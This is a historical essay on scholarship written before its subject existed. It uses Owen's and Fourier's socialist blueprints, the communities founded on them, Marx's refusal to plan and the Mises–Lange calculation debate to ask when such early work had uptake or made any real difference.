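# Scholarship written decades before a technology existed: what proved useful and what was wasted

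## What preparatory scholarship is and how to judge its use

Preparatory scholarship is reasoned written work on how to govern, judge or organise a technology or social system before it exists. Social reformers in the early nineteenth century designed socialist societies in detail when no country had one. Novelists and physicists wrote about atomic weapons before 1945, and lawyers wrote about outer space before the first satellite flew in 1957. Theologians and philosophers argued over human cloning in the 1960s, when nobody had cloned a mammal. More recently, cryptographers began designing ciphers to withstand a large quantum computer before anyone had built one.

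The lead time of an early text is the number of years between its publication and the arrival of its subject. A satellite arrives on a particular day, but a planned economy or a quantum computer comes in stages, so the lead time for work on either is a range. The minimum lead time for work to count as early is a matter of convention. AI Impacts, in *Examples of early action on risks*, set it at fifteen years before the expected event. Policy scholars use a related term, anticipatory governance, which *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), following a definition by Guston, uses for the capacity of institutions to manage new technologies while they can still intervene effectively. That capacity can include offices, budgets and surveys, whereas preparatory scholarship is only the writing.

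This report covers planned social systems as well as machines because both can be written about before there is a working example to observe. Someone designing a socialist economy in 1820, like someone drafting rules for moon landings in 1930, has to guess how people will behave when the time comes. The political scientist Charles Lindblom held that taking small steps, with the affected parties adjusting to one another along the way, helps to prevent the worst mistakes of centralised planning. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) shows how strongly this influenced David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, who applied similar reasoning to nuclear power, high-rise building and large irrigation schemes. Unlike a jurist writing about rockets, a person who describes a new society may also found it, so the writing can help to bring about what its author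 was preparing for.

### Six kinds of early work

A warning describes a harm in order to get someone to prevent it. Alexander Fleming warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that once anyone could buy penicillin in a shop, people would take too little of it and breed resistant microbes. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) lists this case as promising for further study. A forecast need not call for action. *Better anticipating unintended consequences* (Andrews, 2024) distinguishes prediction, which picks out the single most likely future, from forecasting, which adds a date, and from foresight, which works through several plausible futures. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968), which predicted mass starvation in the 1970s, was both a warning and a forecast in this strict sense, though its subject was population rather than a machine.

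Other authors list problems and define concepts without predicting what will happen, and later writers can use these to organize their questions. De Jong (2025), for example, coined the term "ethics readiness" in *Ethics Readiness of Technology* for how close a technology is to being ready for detailed ethical scrutiny, and tried the term out on quantum technologies. Some authors go further and argue for a particular answer to a moral question. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) gives the example of driverless cars, where debate over how a machine should choose between lives in an unavoidable crash began while engineers were still testing the cars.

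Draft rules put the answer into a form that an official could adopt, as the lawyer Vladimír Mandl tried to do for spaceflight in a 1932 book. The most ambitious draft rules are blueprints, which are detailed designs for an institution or a whole society rather than principles, warnings or lists of problems. Technical solutions are things that engineers can run, such as the cryptographic techniques that Open Quantum Safe, an open-source project, develops to resist attack by quantum computers.

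The kinds overlap, and a single book may contain four of them, but they are worth distinguishing because they go wrong in different ways. An author who predicts the wrong decade has made a bad forecast, but the same author's list of problems may be just as useful despite the error. A blueprint is more likely to be wrong than a principle because its author has to be right about many details and how they fit together.

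### Anticipation, uptake and counterfactual difference

Praise for an early author usually combines three claims that need different evidence. The weakest is anticipation, which means that the author wrote something that later proved right or that others adopted, whether or not anyone had read it. Anyone can check this by comparing the early text with a later one.

Uptake is documented use of the early text, or of its author, by the people who later had to make decisions about the technology. The evidence is in citations, committee minutes, letters and marked-up drafts. The definition includes the author because a government may ignore a book but hire the person who wrote it.

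Counterfactual difference is what would have happened differently if nobody had done the early work. No single document can establish it, because nobody can observe a history without that work. A historian has to argue for it indirectly, for instance by showing that nobody else in the negotiations was proposing the clause in question, or that another country faced the same choice without the early work and chose differently.

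An invented case shows how much the three can differ. Suppose that in 1921 a schoolteacher, Anna Lind, prints a pamphlet on rainmaking machines, which do not yet exist. She argues that no country should make rain without giving its neighbours thirty days' notice. She sells forty copies. Engineers learn to make rain in 1961, and a 1968 treaty requires every state to give its neighbours the same thirty days' notice. In 1990 a historian finds the pamphlet in an attic.

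Lind anticipated the treaty's thirty-day period exactly, with a lead time of forty years. But she does not appear in the minutes of the treaty conference, no delegate owned a copy of her work, and the drafters took the thirty days from a 1912 convention on river dams. Her work had no uptake, and it made no counterfactual difference because the treaty would read the same without it.

If a delegate had instead owned the pamphlet and read a paragraph of it aloud in committee, that would count as uptake, and a historian could cite the minutes to prove it. But if the river convention was already before the committee and four delegations had already proposed thirty days, the reading probably changed nothing. A speaker may quote an early text to embellish a decision the committee has already reached.

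The first version of the story has real parallels in science. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, drawing on the sociologist Robert Merton, notes that many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death and that other scientists rediscovered them.

An early text's counterfactual effect can be large or small, and it can be harmful. The text may bring a decision forward by five years without changing what is decided. It may also lead officials to adopt a bad design because no other was available.

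### The Collingridge dilemma

Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) gives the main theoretical reason to expect trouble for preparatory scholarship. People can easily change a technology while it is young, but at that stage "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to warrant controlling it (quoted in Genus and Stirling). Once those consequences are plain, control "has become costly and slow".

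The early ignorance is partly due to scale, since some problems appear only once a technology is widely used. The historian Melvin Kranzberg observed that many technology-related problems arise when people use apparently benign technologies on a massive scale. One of his examples was the pesticide DDT, which farmers and health workers at first welcomed. Control is lost later as firms and users develop an interest in keeping the technology and other technologies come to rely on it, a condition that Collingridge called entrenchment. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* presents cars as an example of the usual order of events, in which people put millions of dirty cars on the road before they started cleaning them up.

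Early work is attractive because, if a technology is easiest to shape at the start, that is also when scholars have the best chance of influencing it, and no industry exists yet to resist them. But the work is unreliable because that is also when least is known about the technology. De Jong borrows the phrase "doubly fictional" from two earlier scholars, because neither the technology nor its consequences have materialised. She also reports the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's complaint that ethicists slide from "if this were possible, it would raise a problem" to treating the problem as real, and so spend effort on unlikely scenarios instead of more pressing questions.

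Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, note that Collingridge was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean, and that the dilemma rests on separate assumptions about time, knowledge and who has the power to act. The extreme form of the dilemma, that adequate control is always impossible, is false. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds many risks that industrial democracies managed well. In most of the successes, the harm came through a familiar mechanism, such as a known pollutant or a known flow of energy, even if the machine was new, so regulators did not have to wait for the damage to understand it. Regulation was harder where the causal mechanism was itself new, where the risk depended on how people and governments responded to the invention, or where the technology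 was a diffuse capability without clear boundaries.

That evidence comes from regulators who mostly acted as a technology arrived or afterward, not from authors writing decades ahead. Still, it suggests that early authors should have done better on dangers that follow from physics they already understood than on dangers that depend on politics, which older cases can test.

It should also matter how much feedback scholars can get, before the technology arrives, on whether their preparation would work. A cryptographer who proposes a cipher against quantum computers can invite colleagues to attack its mathematics now. They can expose a weak design, though they cannot rule out every future attack. Someone who writes a constitution for a society that does not exist has no comparable way to find the mistakes, except by founding a small society to test it.

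*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma was insurmountable. His remedy was to stop relying on foresight and to prefer decisions that people can reverse easily. That meant keeping several options open, avoiding very large units with high fixed costs, and choosing designs in which mistakes show early and do little damage. De Jong objects that an engineer needs some foresight even to know where a design should be flexible. She adds that adaptability alone cannot fully deal with certain harms, such as a quantum computer undermining current security protocols. If she is right, some preparation has to come early, even when little is known. Collingridge also thought that past decisions of a similar class might provide the knowledge needed to avoid big mistakes with a new technology, even when nobody had experience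 operating it.

### Traps in reading the record

People generally look for early work by starting from something that arrived and searching backwards for someone who foresaw it. This finds the successes but misses texts about things that never came and texts that nobody had a reason to reopen. The AI Impacts survey, for example, gathered its leads by searching the internet, asking friends and colleagues and offering a bounty, which favours cases that somebody already remembers. Anna Lind's thirty days could have been a lucky guess, but that is hard to tell when hers is the only pamphlet found. If two hundred people had written about rainmaking, and each had picked one of a dozen round numbers for the notice period, about seventeen would have picked thirty days by luck.

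A handful of successes therefore means little unless we know how many attempts were made. AI Impacts asked whether successful early efforts are rare because few people try or because most who try fail. For most subjects, nobody knows the number of attempts. We can also overestimate failure, since historians write about spectacular failures as readily as successes and neglect the dull texts in between.

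Scholars also tell stories about the founders of their fields. A textbook author who opens with a pioneer gives the subject a pedigree, and has little reason to ask whether any official ever read the pioneer's book. Quentin Skinner's *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* (1969) is the standard attack on this habit. Skinner argued that historians turn the past into mythology when they describe authors as doing things they could not have understood themselves to be doing. One of his examples is Marsilius of Padua, a medieval writer who made some typically Aristotelian remarks about rulers carrying out laws that the people make. Modern scholars debated whether Marsilius had a doctrine of the separation of powers, although the terms of that doctrine took shape centuries after his death. Claims that an early writer on technology "already had" a later treaty or regulation deserve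 the same suspicion. The remedy is to ask what the author was proposing, to whom, and against what alternatives.

A search for uptake can also miss real influence. Muller explains in *A Mertonian Toolkit* that Merton's phrase "obliteration by incorporation" describes ideas absorbed so completely that people keep using and teaching them but stop naming whoever first formulated them. Missing citations are therefore weak evidence that a book went unread, but they are no evidence that it was read, let alone that it had deep influence.

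The hardest problem in judging the use of early work is that several people often reach the same idea independently. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, pointed to a list of some 150 such cases that the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had compiled by 1922. He explained that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators turn to the problem, and he noted that many people had independently reached this idea too, over a span of centuries. Merton thought that even discoveries with a single author would have been made by others if the first discoverer had not forestalled them. As the historian John Hedley Brooke summarizes it, if Darwin had not got there first, someone else would have. Second discoverers who hear the news in time may never publish, so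 the surviving record probably understates how replaceable the first one was.

If that holds for early writing on law and ethics, many claims that a work made a difference are really claims about timing. An author whose idea three others would have published within five years made it available at most five years sooner, which may matter a great deal, but only if the decision was made in that time. But Merton's evidence concerns science, where independent researchers study the same natural world. A treaty or a constitution can take many workable forms, and the claim that its drafters would converge in the same way rests only on analogy. They may converge because they share a precedent. The delegates found their thirty days in the river convention of 1912, and Lind could have found hers there too.

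## Socialist blueprints and the communities built from them, 1800–1870

In the early nineteenth century, several reformers designed whole economies on paper. Robert Owen, a Welsh manufacturer who ran the cotton mills at New Lanark in Scotland, planned farming villages. Charles Fourier, a French commercial clerk, planned a community in which people would work because they enjoyed it. The disciples of Henri de Saint-Simon, a French aristocrat who died in 1825, planned to run industry through banks. Marx and Engels later criticised such detailed designs, but Owen and Fourier had at least each proposed to test his by building one settlement.

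### Owen's villages

A committee of gentlemen in Lanarkshire asked Owen for a remedy for unemployment. His *Report to the County of Lanark* (1820) proposed a new kind of village and described it in detail, including the heating valves. Each village would hold 300 to 2,000 people, preferably 800 to 1,200. Each person would need half an acre to an acre and a half, so a village of 1,200 would need 600 to 1,800 acres.

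Owen's buildings would form a large parallelogram. Private apartments without kitchens would take up three sides, and a central row would hold the church, the schools, a common kitchen and dining rooms. Children would sleep in shared dormitories and attend one school from two to six and another from six to twelve. The adults would dig the fields with spades instead of ploughing them, which meant replacing each horse with eight or ten people. Owen had some evidence that this would pay. William Falla, a nurseryman near Newcastle, cultivated about a hundred acres by spade, and over four years of trials his bigger crops had more than covered the cost of the extra labour.

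Villages would trade with one another at cost, measured in labour. Owen's unit was an average day's work, which he thought should be worth at least five shillings. Villages would issue paper notes representing this labour, but only against goods already in their stores. Within a village, members could take what they needed. Landowners or parishes who paid for a village would appoint its managers. In villages that workers founded themselves, everyone aged 35 to 45 would sit on the governing committee, so there would be no elections.

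Owen admitted that "many partial failures may be anticipated", and that nobody could fit so many parts together correctly before trying them. He still predicted that one working village would create a general desire for others, which would multiply rapidly. He also said there was "nothing new in the separate parts of the proposed practice". This was largely true, since he had tried several of the parts at New Lanark, but nobody had tried the combination.

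### Fourier's phalanx

Fourier thought people hated work because of the way employers arranged it. He called his community a phalanx and calculated its ideal population from a theory of personality. He reckoned that 810 men would supply the necessary range of temperaments, and he doubled the figure to 1,620 to include women (*The Utopian Vision of Charles Fourier*, edited by Jonathan Beecher and Richard Bienvenu, 1971).

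Members would work in small groups that chose their own tasks and competed with one another. One series of pear-growers had 32 groups, arranged by the hardness of the fruit. Because Fourier believed that enthusiasm for a job lasts at most two hours, he had people change work about eight times a day. His sample schedule for a June day has a poor member called Lucas start in the stables at four in the morning, then move on to gardening, reaping, vegetables, the barnyard, forestry, a workshop and irrigation. The sessions last no more than two hours each and total fourteen and a half hours. Fourier expected the variety to be so refreshing that Lucas could sleep only five and a half hours and get up eager to start again.

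Fourier planned to coordinate all this at an evening meeting called the Exchange. He supposed that 1,200 people would each arrange twenty sessions, and that 24 negotiators, hand signals and iron wires would help them complete the resulting 24,000 transactions in half an hour, or 800 a minute. In *Theory of Social Organization*, he assigned the dirty jobs to a Juvenile Legion of children aged nine to sixteen because he thought children like playing in dirt.

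Fourier's phalanx kept private property. In *Administrative Institutions and Practices* (1822), he divided its ownership into 1,728 shares and gave five-twelfths of its yearly profit to labour, four-twelfths to capital and three-twelfths to talent, by which he meant theoretical and practical knowledge. Poor members would receive a year's food, clothing and lodging in advance.

Suppose a phalanx makes a profit of 518,400 francs, of which labour receives 216,000, capital 172,800 (100 francs a share) and talent 129,600. Fourier wanted to reward each person's contribution, and this example uses hours worked as a simple stand-in. If the members have worked 4,320,000 hours in all, each hour earns five centimes. Lucas has worked 4,000 hours and owns one share, so he earns 200 francs for labour and 100 for capital. If his food, clothing and lodging cost 250 francs, he has 50 left. Mondor, a rich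 member, has worked 3,000 hours and owns fifty shares, so he earns 150 francs for labour and 5,000 for capital. He also earns 350 francs from the talent fund for his skill with pheasants, which brings his total to 5,500 francs.

If the profit falls by half, Lucas earns only 150 francs and the phalanx has lost 100 francs on him. Fourier ruled this out because he expected contented workers to do in one hour what wage-earners did in three. The guarantee to the poor therefore depended on a guess about productivity. John Stuart Mill understood the guarantee differently. In the passage that Cunliffe and Erreygers quote, he describes the phalanx as first setting aside a minimum for every member, whether or not they can work, and then dividing the rest. Fourier also intended small shareholders to earn a higher rate on their capital than rich ones, which would narrow the gap between Lucas and Mondor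 a little.

Fourier's theory was hard to test on a small scale because it needed hundreds of different personalities. In *The Phalanstery*, he reports the sceptics' joke that he should first try to reconcile three families under one roof. Beecher and Bienvenu explain that he also considered the parts of his plan useless in isolation. He thought a guaranteed income would make people idle unless work was pleasant, and pleasant workshops would still feel like slavery without the income. In *The Establishment of a Trial Phalanx* (1822), he therefore asked a monarch or a rich company for a square league of land and 1,500 or 1,600 people. He promised investors twelve times their money, plus about twenty million francs from admitting spectators.

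### Industry run by banks

The Saint-Simonians complained that idle heirs controlled capital which capable people could use better. In lectures of 1828 and 1829 they proposed to abolish inheritance and let banks take over the owners' role. Local and specialised banks would collect requests for capital from each district and trade. A central bank would compare these requests with what the country could produce, draw up a general budget and send credit back down to the people most able to use it.

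Yonnet (2004), in *Claude-Henri de Saint-Simon, Industrialism and Bankers*, traces the idea that banking organises society to Saint-Simon himself, and describes the result as a centralised corporatism without money. His disciples were also interested in existing banks, and a collection of their writings edited by the economist Gilles Jacoud includes a lecture by Isaac Pereire, a young member of the movement, on how to transform these banks. Unlike a phalanx, a national credit system could not be tried by a few hundred enthusiasts living together, so nobody tested the complete design, though a banker could use part of it.

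### The settlements

Owen first tried to raise money in Scotland. According to The Peel Web, a British history site, he estimated the cost at £750,000 but agreed to begin with £50,000. A supporter, A. J. Hamilton, offered land at Motherwell, and Owen subscribed £10,000 before withdrawing. In 1825 he instead bought a complete town in Indiana from the Harmonists, a German religious sect that held property in common, and renamed it New Harmony.

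New Harmony was a poor test of Owen's Report. Its people lived in the Harmonists' houses rather than in a parallelogram, and an elected council governed them instead of the committee of middle-aged members Owen had proposed. Owen invited almost anyone, then left for several months. About 800 or 900 people came, but too few were farmers or skilled craftsmen. His son Robert Dale Owen remembered sincere believers mixed with lazy theorists and a few swindlers. The members repeatedly rewrote their constitution, quarrelled over who owned what, and split into smaller communities. New World Encyclopedia's *Robert Owen* dates the experiment from 1825 to 1828, but the common enterprise had broken up by 1827. The Harmonists had prospered in the same buildings before moving to Pennsylvania, where their society lasted into the twentieth century.

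Owen tested his labour notes separately in London, at an exchange he opened in 1832. Craftsmen brought in goods and received notes for the cost of materials plus their hours of work, which the valuers converted at sixpence an hour. The exchange closed in 1834. It took its prices for materials, and in effect its wage, from the money economy it was supposed to replace. Unwanted goods piled up when the valuers priced them too high.

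Fourier's followers first tried his plan in France in 1833, at Condé-sur-Vesgre, and he disowned the attempt. Many more attempts followed in the United States after his death. Albert Brisbane, an American who had studied with him, published a simplified version of the plan in 1840 and then promoted it in the *New-York Tribune*. Americans founded roughly thirty phalanxes in the 1840s. Most closed within three years, though the best-known ones lasted longer.

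| Community | Years | Members at peak | Recorded reasons for closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Harmony, Indiana | 1825–1827 | about 800–900 | Open admission, few skilled workers, disputes over property and government |
| Brook Farm, Massachusetts | 1841–1847, a phalanx from 1844 | over 100 | Debt, and a fire in 1846 that destroyed its unfinished, uninsured main building |
| Wisconsin Phalanx | 1844–1850 | about 180 | Disagreement over communal living; members sold the land while still solvent |
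| North American Phalanx, New Jersey | 1843–1856 | about 150 | A split among members, then a fire that destroyed its mills in 1854 |

These communities used some of Fourier's design. They issued shares and organised work into groups and series, and the North American Phalanx paid more for disagreeable jobs. But they had about a tenth of the people he specified and very little capital. Beecher and Bienvenu point out that none met his standards, and they suggest that his American converts had not read the specifications carefully enough. They cite Nathaniel Hawthorne's complaint from Brook Farm that a man's soul could perish "under a dung-heap". But Hawthorne wrote that in 1841, three years before Brook Farm adopted Fourier's system, so he cannot have been describing a badly run phalanx.

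Defenders are right that nobody followed the instructions, but they could say the same of any sufficiently demanding blueprint. If a plan works only with 1,620 well-chosen people and a fortune in capital, the difficulty of assembling both is a fault in the plan.

### How long utopian communities last

The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter (1972) studied 30 American communities of the nineteenth century and counted the nine that lasted at least 25 years as successes. She found that these nine demanded more from their members than the failures did, for instance by requiring them to hand over their property, give up outside ties or take part in regular group rituals.

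Later studies concentrated on religion. According to the evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson, the anthropologist Richard Sosis calculated from compilations of nineteenth-century communes that religious ones lasted an average of 25.3 years and secular ones 6.4. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, then examined the rules and rituals of 83 communes to see whether the sacrifices they required of members explained the gap. Religious communes that required more sacrifices lasted longer, but the number required made no clear difference among secular communes. This counts against the idea that a commune can last longer simply by requiring more sacrifice.

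Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, object that much of the earlier work, including Kanter's and a 1973 study of 143 communes by Stephan and Stephan, related religion to survival while controlling for little else. Religious communes may have differed in other ways. The Harmonists, for example, shared a language and a history of migration. In the 2006 sample of 454 modern American communes, religion had no significant direct effect on survival after other factors were controlled for, but population, land ownership and the commune's age did predict survival. Both results can be right, because a modern commune old enough to appear in a survey has already survived the years when communes are most likely to fail.

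None of these studies compares communes that had a detailed blueprint with communes that didn't, so they cannot show whether the blueprints helped or hurt. They do provide a baseline. If the typical secular commune lasted about six years, New Harmony did badly, the Wisconsin Phalanx was ordinary and the North American Phalanx did rather well. Secular communes of many designs collapsed quickly, so the quick collapse of most phalanxes is weaker evidence against Fourier's design than it first appears.

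### What outlived the designs

Two of Owen's most lasting achievements came before his report of 1820. *A New View of Society* (1813) described a playground where two-year-olds would be taught to try to make their companions happy. Owen opened the building for this at New Lanark on 1 January 1816 and explained its aims in *An Address to the Inhabitants of New Lanark*, written for the occasion. His infant teacher, James Buchanan, moved to London and ran a similar school there from about 1819, and Samuel Wilderspin, who learned from Buchanan, spread infant schools around Britain. Owen's idea was clearly taken up, and it passed from one teacher to another. He was not the only possible source, since the pastor Jean-Frédéric Oberlin had organised schools for small children in Alsace decades earlier, but the British schools do trace back to New Lanark.

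The Open University, in its course on *A New View of Society*, also notes that Owen was closely involved in the factory movement. He drafted proposals in 1815 to limit children's working hours, and Parliament passed a much weaker law for cotton mills in 1819. Because the law addressed visible harms in existing factories, it did not depend on his plan for villages, which he had yet to describe in full.

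Consumer cooperatives have a better claim to descend from the blueprint. In 1844 a group of 28 working people, several of them followers of Owen, founded a shop in Rochdale, Lancashire. Their published aims included a self-supporting colony much like one of his villages, which the shop was supposed to help pay for, but they never built it. The shop succeeded because it sold sound goods for cash and returned the surplus to members in proportion to what they bought. A few earlier societies had tried this arrangement, but it does not appear in Owen's report. His vision attracted the founders and gave them a reason to save. Cooperative shops existed before Rochdale and would probably have spread in some form without Owen, though perhaps later and with less conviction.

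Fourier had one comparable success. Jean-Baptiste Godin, a French stove manufacturer who had lost a large part of his fortune in a Fourierist colony in Texas, began building a "social palace" for his workers at Guise in 1859. He kept Fourier's single large building with covered courtyards, and later adopted a division of profits among labour, capital and talent. He dropped the farming and the eight changes of work a day. Godin already had a profitable factory, and his cooperative lasted until 1968.

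The Saint-Simonians had the greatest effect on the wider economy, mostly through their later careers. Isaac Pereire and his brother Émile built railways from the 1830s, and in 1852 they founded the Crédit Mobilier, a bank that sold its own shares to the public and invested the money in railways and industry. Bankers elsewhere in Europe copied it. Isaac had lectured on transforming the banks some twenty years earlier, so he was putting part of his own early work into practice. But the Crédit Mobilier was a private company that answered to shareholders and did nothing to change inheritance, and it collapsed in 1867. The Pereires probably sped up the spread of investment banking in France and beyond, but that spread did not depend on them, since a Belgian bank, the Société Générale, had already been financing industry in the 1830s.

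The Saint-Simonians' contribution to the Suez Canal came even earlier and was easier to replace. Prosper Enfantin, who led them after their founder's death, took a party of engineers to Egypt in 1833 to promote a canal, and in 1846 he set up a society to survey the route. Napoleon's engineers had already surveyed the isthmus in 1799. Ferdinand de Lesseps, a former French diplomat, knew both sets of studies when he obtained the concession in 1854. He chose a direct route over the longer one that Enfantin's colleague Paulin Talabot preferred, and kept Enfantin out of the company that built the canal.

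## Marx's refusal to plan and what Soviet planners used, 1870–1930

Karl Marx admired Owen's and Fourier's attacks on capitalism, but he thought socialists should not design the society that would replace it. He made his best-known remark on the subject in the afterword to the second German edition of *Capital* (1873). A Paris journal run by followers of the philosopher Auguste Comte had complained that the book merely analysed existing facts, and Marx joked that the journal wanted him to write recipes, perhaps Comtist ones, "for the cook-shops of the future".

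Marx gave no argument there, but his collaborator Friedrich Engels later did. Around 1875 Eugen Dühring, a Berlin lecturer, announced his conversion to socialism and published what Engels later called "a complete practical plan for the reorganization of society". Engels replied in *Anti-Dühring* and turned part of it into a pamphlet, *Socialism: Utopian and Scientific* (1880). He argued that Owen, Fourier and Saint-Simon wrote while capitalist industry was still immature, so they had to invent solutions that could not yet be found in economic conditions. He thought that the more completely they worked out the details, the more they drifted into fantasy.

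### Undemocratic, impossible or unnecessary

In *On Marxian Utopophobia*, the political theorist David Leopold finds three separate arguments in these writings: that blueprints are undemocratic, impossible and unnecessary. He rejects each as a reason to avoid design altogether.

A blueprint might be undemocratic because its author decides how other people will live. Engels declined to describe relations between the sexes under socialism because a new generation "will not care a damn" what his own generation thought they should do. Leopold replies that drawing up a plan does not by itself take choices away from anyone, just as a tourist who hates heights can skip the Eiffel Tower even if a guidebook insists on it. This is right about a book, but it is less reassuring when a party can use the police to enforce its plan. Leopold accepts that democratic concerns should limit what a plan contains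 and how its supporters pursue it.

In an 1881 letter to the Dutch socialist Ferdinand Domela Nieuwenhuis, Marx argued that blueprints for socialism are impossible. Dutch socialists wanted a congress to discuss which laws to pass once they had won power. Marx answered that this would depend entirely on the circumstances at the time, and that nobody can solve an equation that lacks the elements of its solution. Before 1789, he wrote, no one in France had "the least idea" how the bourgeoisie would carry out its demands. Leopold grants that nobody can predict such things accurately, but he denies that a plan must be accurate to be useful. People plan their careers fifteen years ahead and adjust as they go. Marx's argument is strong against the Dutch question about laws for the first weeks in office, but weaker against questions that do not depend on the date, such as how planners should choose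 between two ways of making the same thing.

The claim that blueprints are unnecessary rests on Marx's theory of history. He and Engels believed that capitalism was already producing the basic structure of socialism, so revolutionaries had only to help it emerge and did not need to design it. Marx saw workers' cooperatives as early forms of the new system. Leopold objects that neither man identified a mechanism that would guarantee workable institutions, and that there has been little sign of one in capitalist countries since. The claim probably had the greatest practical effect of the three, because it encouraged Marxists to look for socialist institutions inside existing capitalism, as Lenin did in 1917.

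Marx made a partial exception to his refusal to plan in 1875. In notes on a German party programme, he described a system in which workers would receive certificates for the hours they worked, after deductions for investment, schools and people unable to work. But he gave no figures and did not explain who would decide what to produce.

### The plans that others wrote

Opponents of the German Social Democrats used this silence against them. In 1893, deputies in the German parliament pressed the party for its plan of the future society (Ionesov and Folomeev, 2023, *Carl Ballod (Karlis Balodis)*). When one of them asked again the following winter, the socialist leader Wilhelm Liebknecht said that only a fool could answer, according to the same paper.

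In *Der Zukunftsstaat* ("The State of the Future"), which he published in 1898 under the name Atlanticus, Carl Ballod, a Latvian-born statistician who worked in Berlin, calculated how much Germany could produce if the state ran the whole economy with the best existing technology. He assumed that people would work the same hours at the same intensity. He estimated that a worker's average income could rise about fourfold, even if the state paid former owners a permanent annuity and rewarded mental work well. His calculation did not require people to become less selfish. Ballod acknowledged that he might have overestimated the savings in labour and that people might work less hard for the state.

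Karl Kautsky, the party's leading theorist, called the book useful in his preface but rejected its criticism of Marx. The party newspaper attacked the book. Ballod feared that socialists would one day win power unprepared, fail because of their dogmatism and discredit socialism for decades. He revised the book in 1919, when he could cite Germany's wartime controls as evidence that a state could take command of an economy. In this version, he calculated that six years of compulsory work from each adult would let the state pay everyone a basic income (Asschenfeldt and Trecker, *From Ludendorff to Lenin*, 2023).

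The Italian economist Enrico Barone, who was not a socialist, treated the problem as algebra. In "The Ministry of Production in the Collectivist State" (1908), he asked what a ministry that owned all land and capital would have to work out in order to make people as well off as possible. Consider a simplified version of his system with 1,000 goods and 50 resources, such as types of labour, land and ore. The ministry needs to find an output and a price for each good and a price for each resource, which makes 2,050 unknowns. It also has 2,050 equations:

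- For each of the 1,000 goods, the amount people want at the going prices equals the amount produced.
- For each of the 1,000 goods, the price equals the cost of the resources that go into it.
- For each of the 50 resources, the amount used equals the amount available.

One equation is redundant, but only relative prices matter, so the ministry can set one price to 1. The same equations describe a competitive market, and Barone concluded that prices, wages and interest would return under socialism, perhaps under different names. He thought the equations could be solved in principle, but that the ministry could not know beforehand what quantities to put in them. The amount of ore or labour needed to make a good depends on which production method is cheapest, and a ministry could discover that only through experiments on a huge scale.

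Otto Neurath, an Austrian philosopher and economist, had been writing about war economies since 1911. He believed the First World War had shown how a state could direct production towards a purpose other than profit. Jacobin's *The Technocratic Socialism of Otto Neurath* (2023) sums up his aim as treating the national economy "as if it were one factory". He got a chance to carry out his plans in the spring of 1919, when he ran a central planning office in Munich and hoped to socialise the whole Bavarian economy within ten years. He wanted planners to compare complete plans by the food, housing and leisure they would provide, without converting these into money. Troops overthrew the Bavarian Soviet Republic in May, long before anyone could learn whether his method worked.

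### The calculation argument

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises thought socialist planning could not work. His 1920 essay "Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth", aimed partly at Neurath, argued that if the state owns all machines and materials, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices. Without those prices, planners cannot tell which way of making something uses up the least of what people value. This argument differed from the familiar complaint that public enterprises produce less than private ones, which Mises had discussed in *Nation, State, and Economy* (1919).

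Suppose planners are choosing between a power station that runs on water and one that runs on coal. To keep the arithmetic short, assume both need only copper and labour. The water station is far from the city, so it needs more copper for its cables.

| | Water station | Coal station |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | 60 tonnes | 20 tonnes |
| Labour | 10,000 days | 14,000 days |
| Cost if copper is 500 marks a tonne and labour 4 marks a day | 70,000 marks | 66,000 marks |
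| Cost if copper is 300 marks a tonne and labour 4 marks a day | 58,000 marks | 62,000 marks |

The water station saves 4,000 days of labour but uses 40 extra tonnes of copper. It is the better choice only if a tonne of copper is worth less than 100 days of labour, and that depends on everything else people could do with the copper. An engineer can supply the top two rows of the table but not the prices.

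Planners who count only labour can choose the wrong station. If miners and smelters need 50 days to produce a tonne of copper, the water station takes 13,000 days of labour in total and the coal station 15,000, so the planners would choose water. But if good ore is scarce and copper sells for 500 marks a tonne, each tonne is worth 125 days of labour, and coal is the better choice. Mises made this objection to labour-time accounting in general, and it also applies to the certificates Marx described.

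The most influential reply came from the Polish economist Oskar Lange, who in 1936 and 1937 built on a proposal by the American Fred Taylor. Lange agreed that planners need prices but thought they could find them by trial and error. A planning board would announce a price for copper and tell managers to use the cheapest method at that price. If it set the price at 300 marks, managers across the country would build water stations and copper would run short. The board would then raise the price, and managers would switch to coal once it passed 400 marks.

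Lange answered the claim that rational calculation under socialism is impossible in principle, but his scheme brought back much of the market. Friedrich Hayek, Mises's former student, doubted that any board could adjust prices fast enough to reflect what people knew about local conditions. Lange had also assumed that managers would obey the rules even with no personal stake in the result. He published his scheme almost twenty years after the Russian Revolution, too late for the revolutionaries to use it.

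### What the Bolsheviks had to hand

The Bolsheviks, the Russian Marxists led by Vladimir Lenin, took power in November 1917 with almost no preparation for running an economy. Socialist Project's *Lenin's Socialism* (2022) explains that Lenin took his theory of socialism directly from Marx and Engels, whose work gave him little guidance on administration. Asschenfeldt and Trecker argue that he and his colleagues filled the gap by drawing on the war economies around them.

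Germany was their favourite example. From August 1914 its War Raw Materials Department controlled more than a hundred materials and allocated them to war industries through non-profit companies. The factories remained privately owned. Yurii Larin, a Russian economist who later became one of Lenin's main economic advisers, described this system for Russian readers in 1915 and 1916.

*Finance Capital* (1910), by the German Social Democrat Rudolf Hilferding, gave Marxists a reason to see German state capitalism as a step towards socialism. Hilferding argued that banks were reorganising industry into cartels, which would eventually merge into one general cartel that planned all production. On that theory, socialists only had to take over the banks and the cartels. A few weeks before the Bolsheviks seized power, Lenin wrote that the existing machinery of economic control "must not, and should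 not, be smashed." In 1918 he urged the Soviet state to "spare no effort" in copying German state capitalism.

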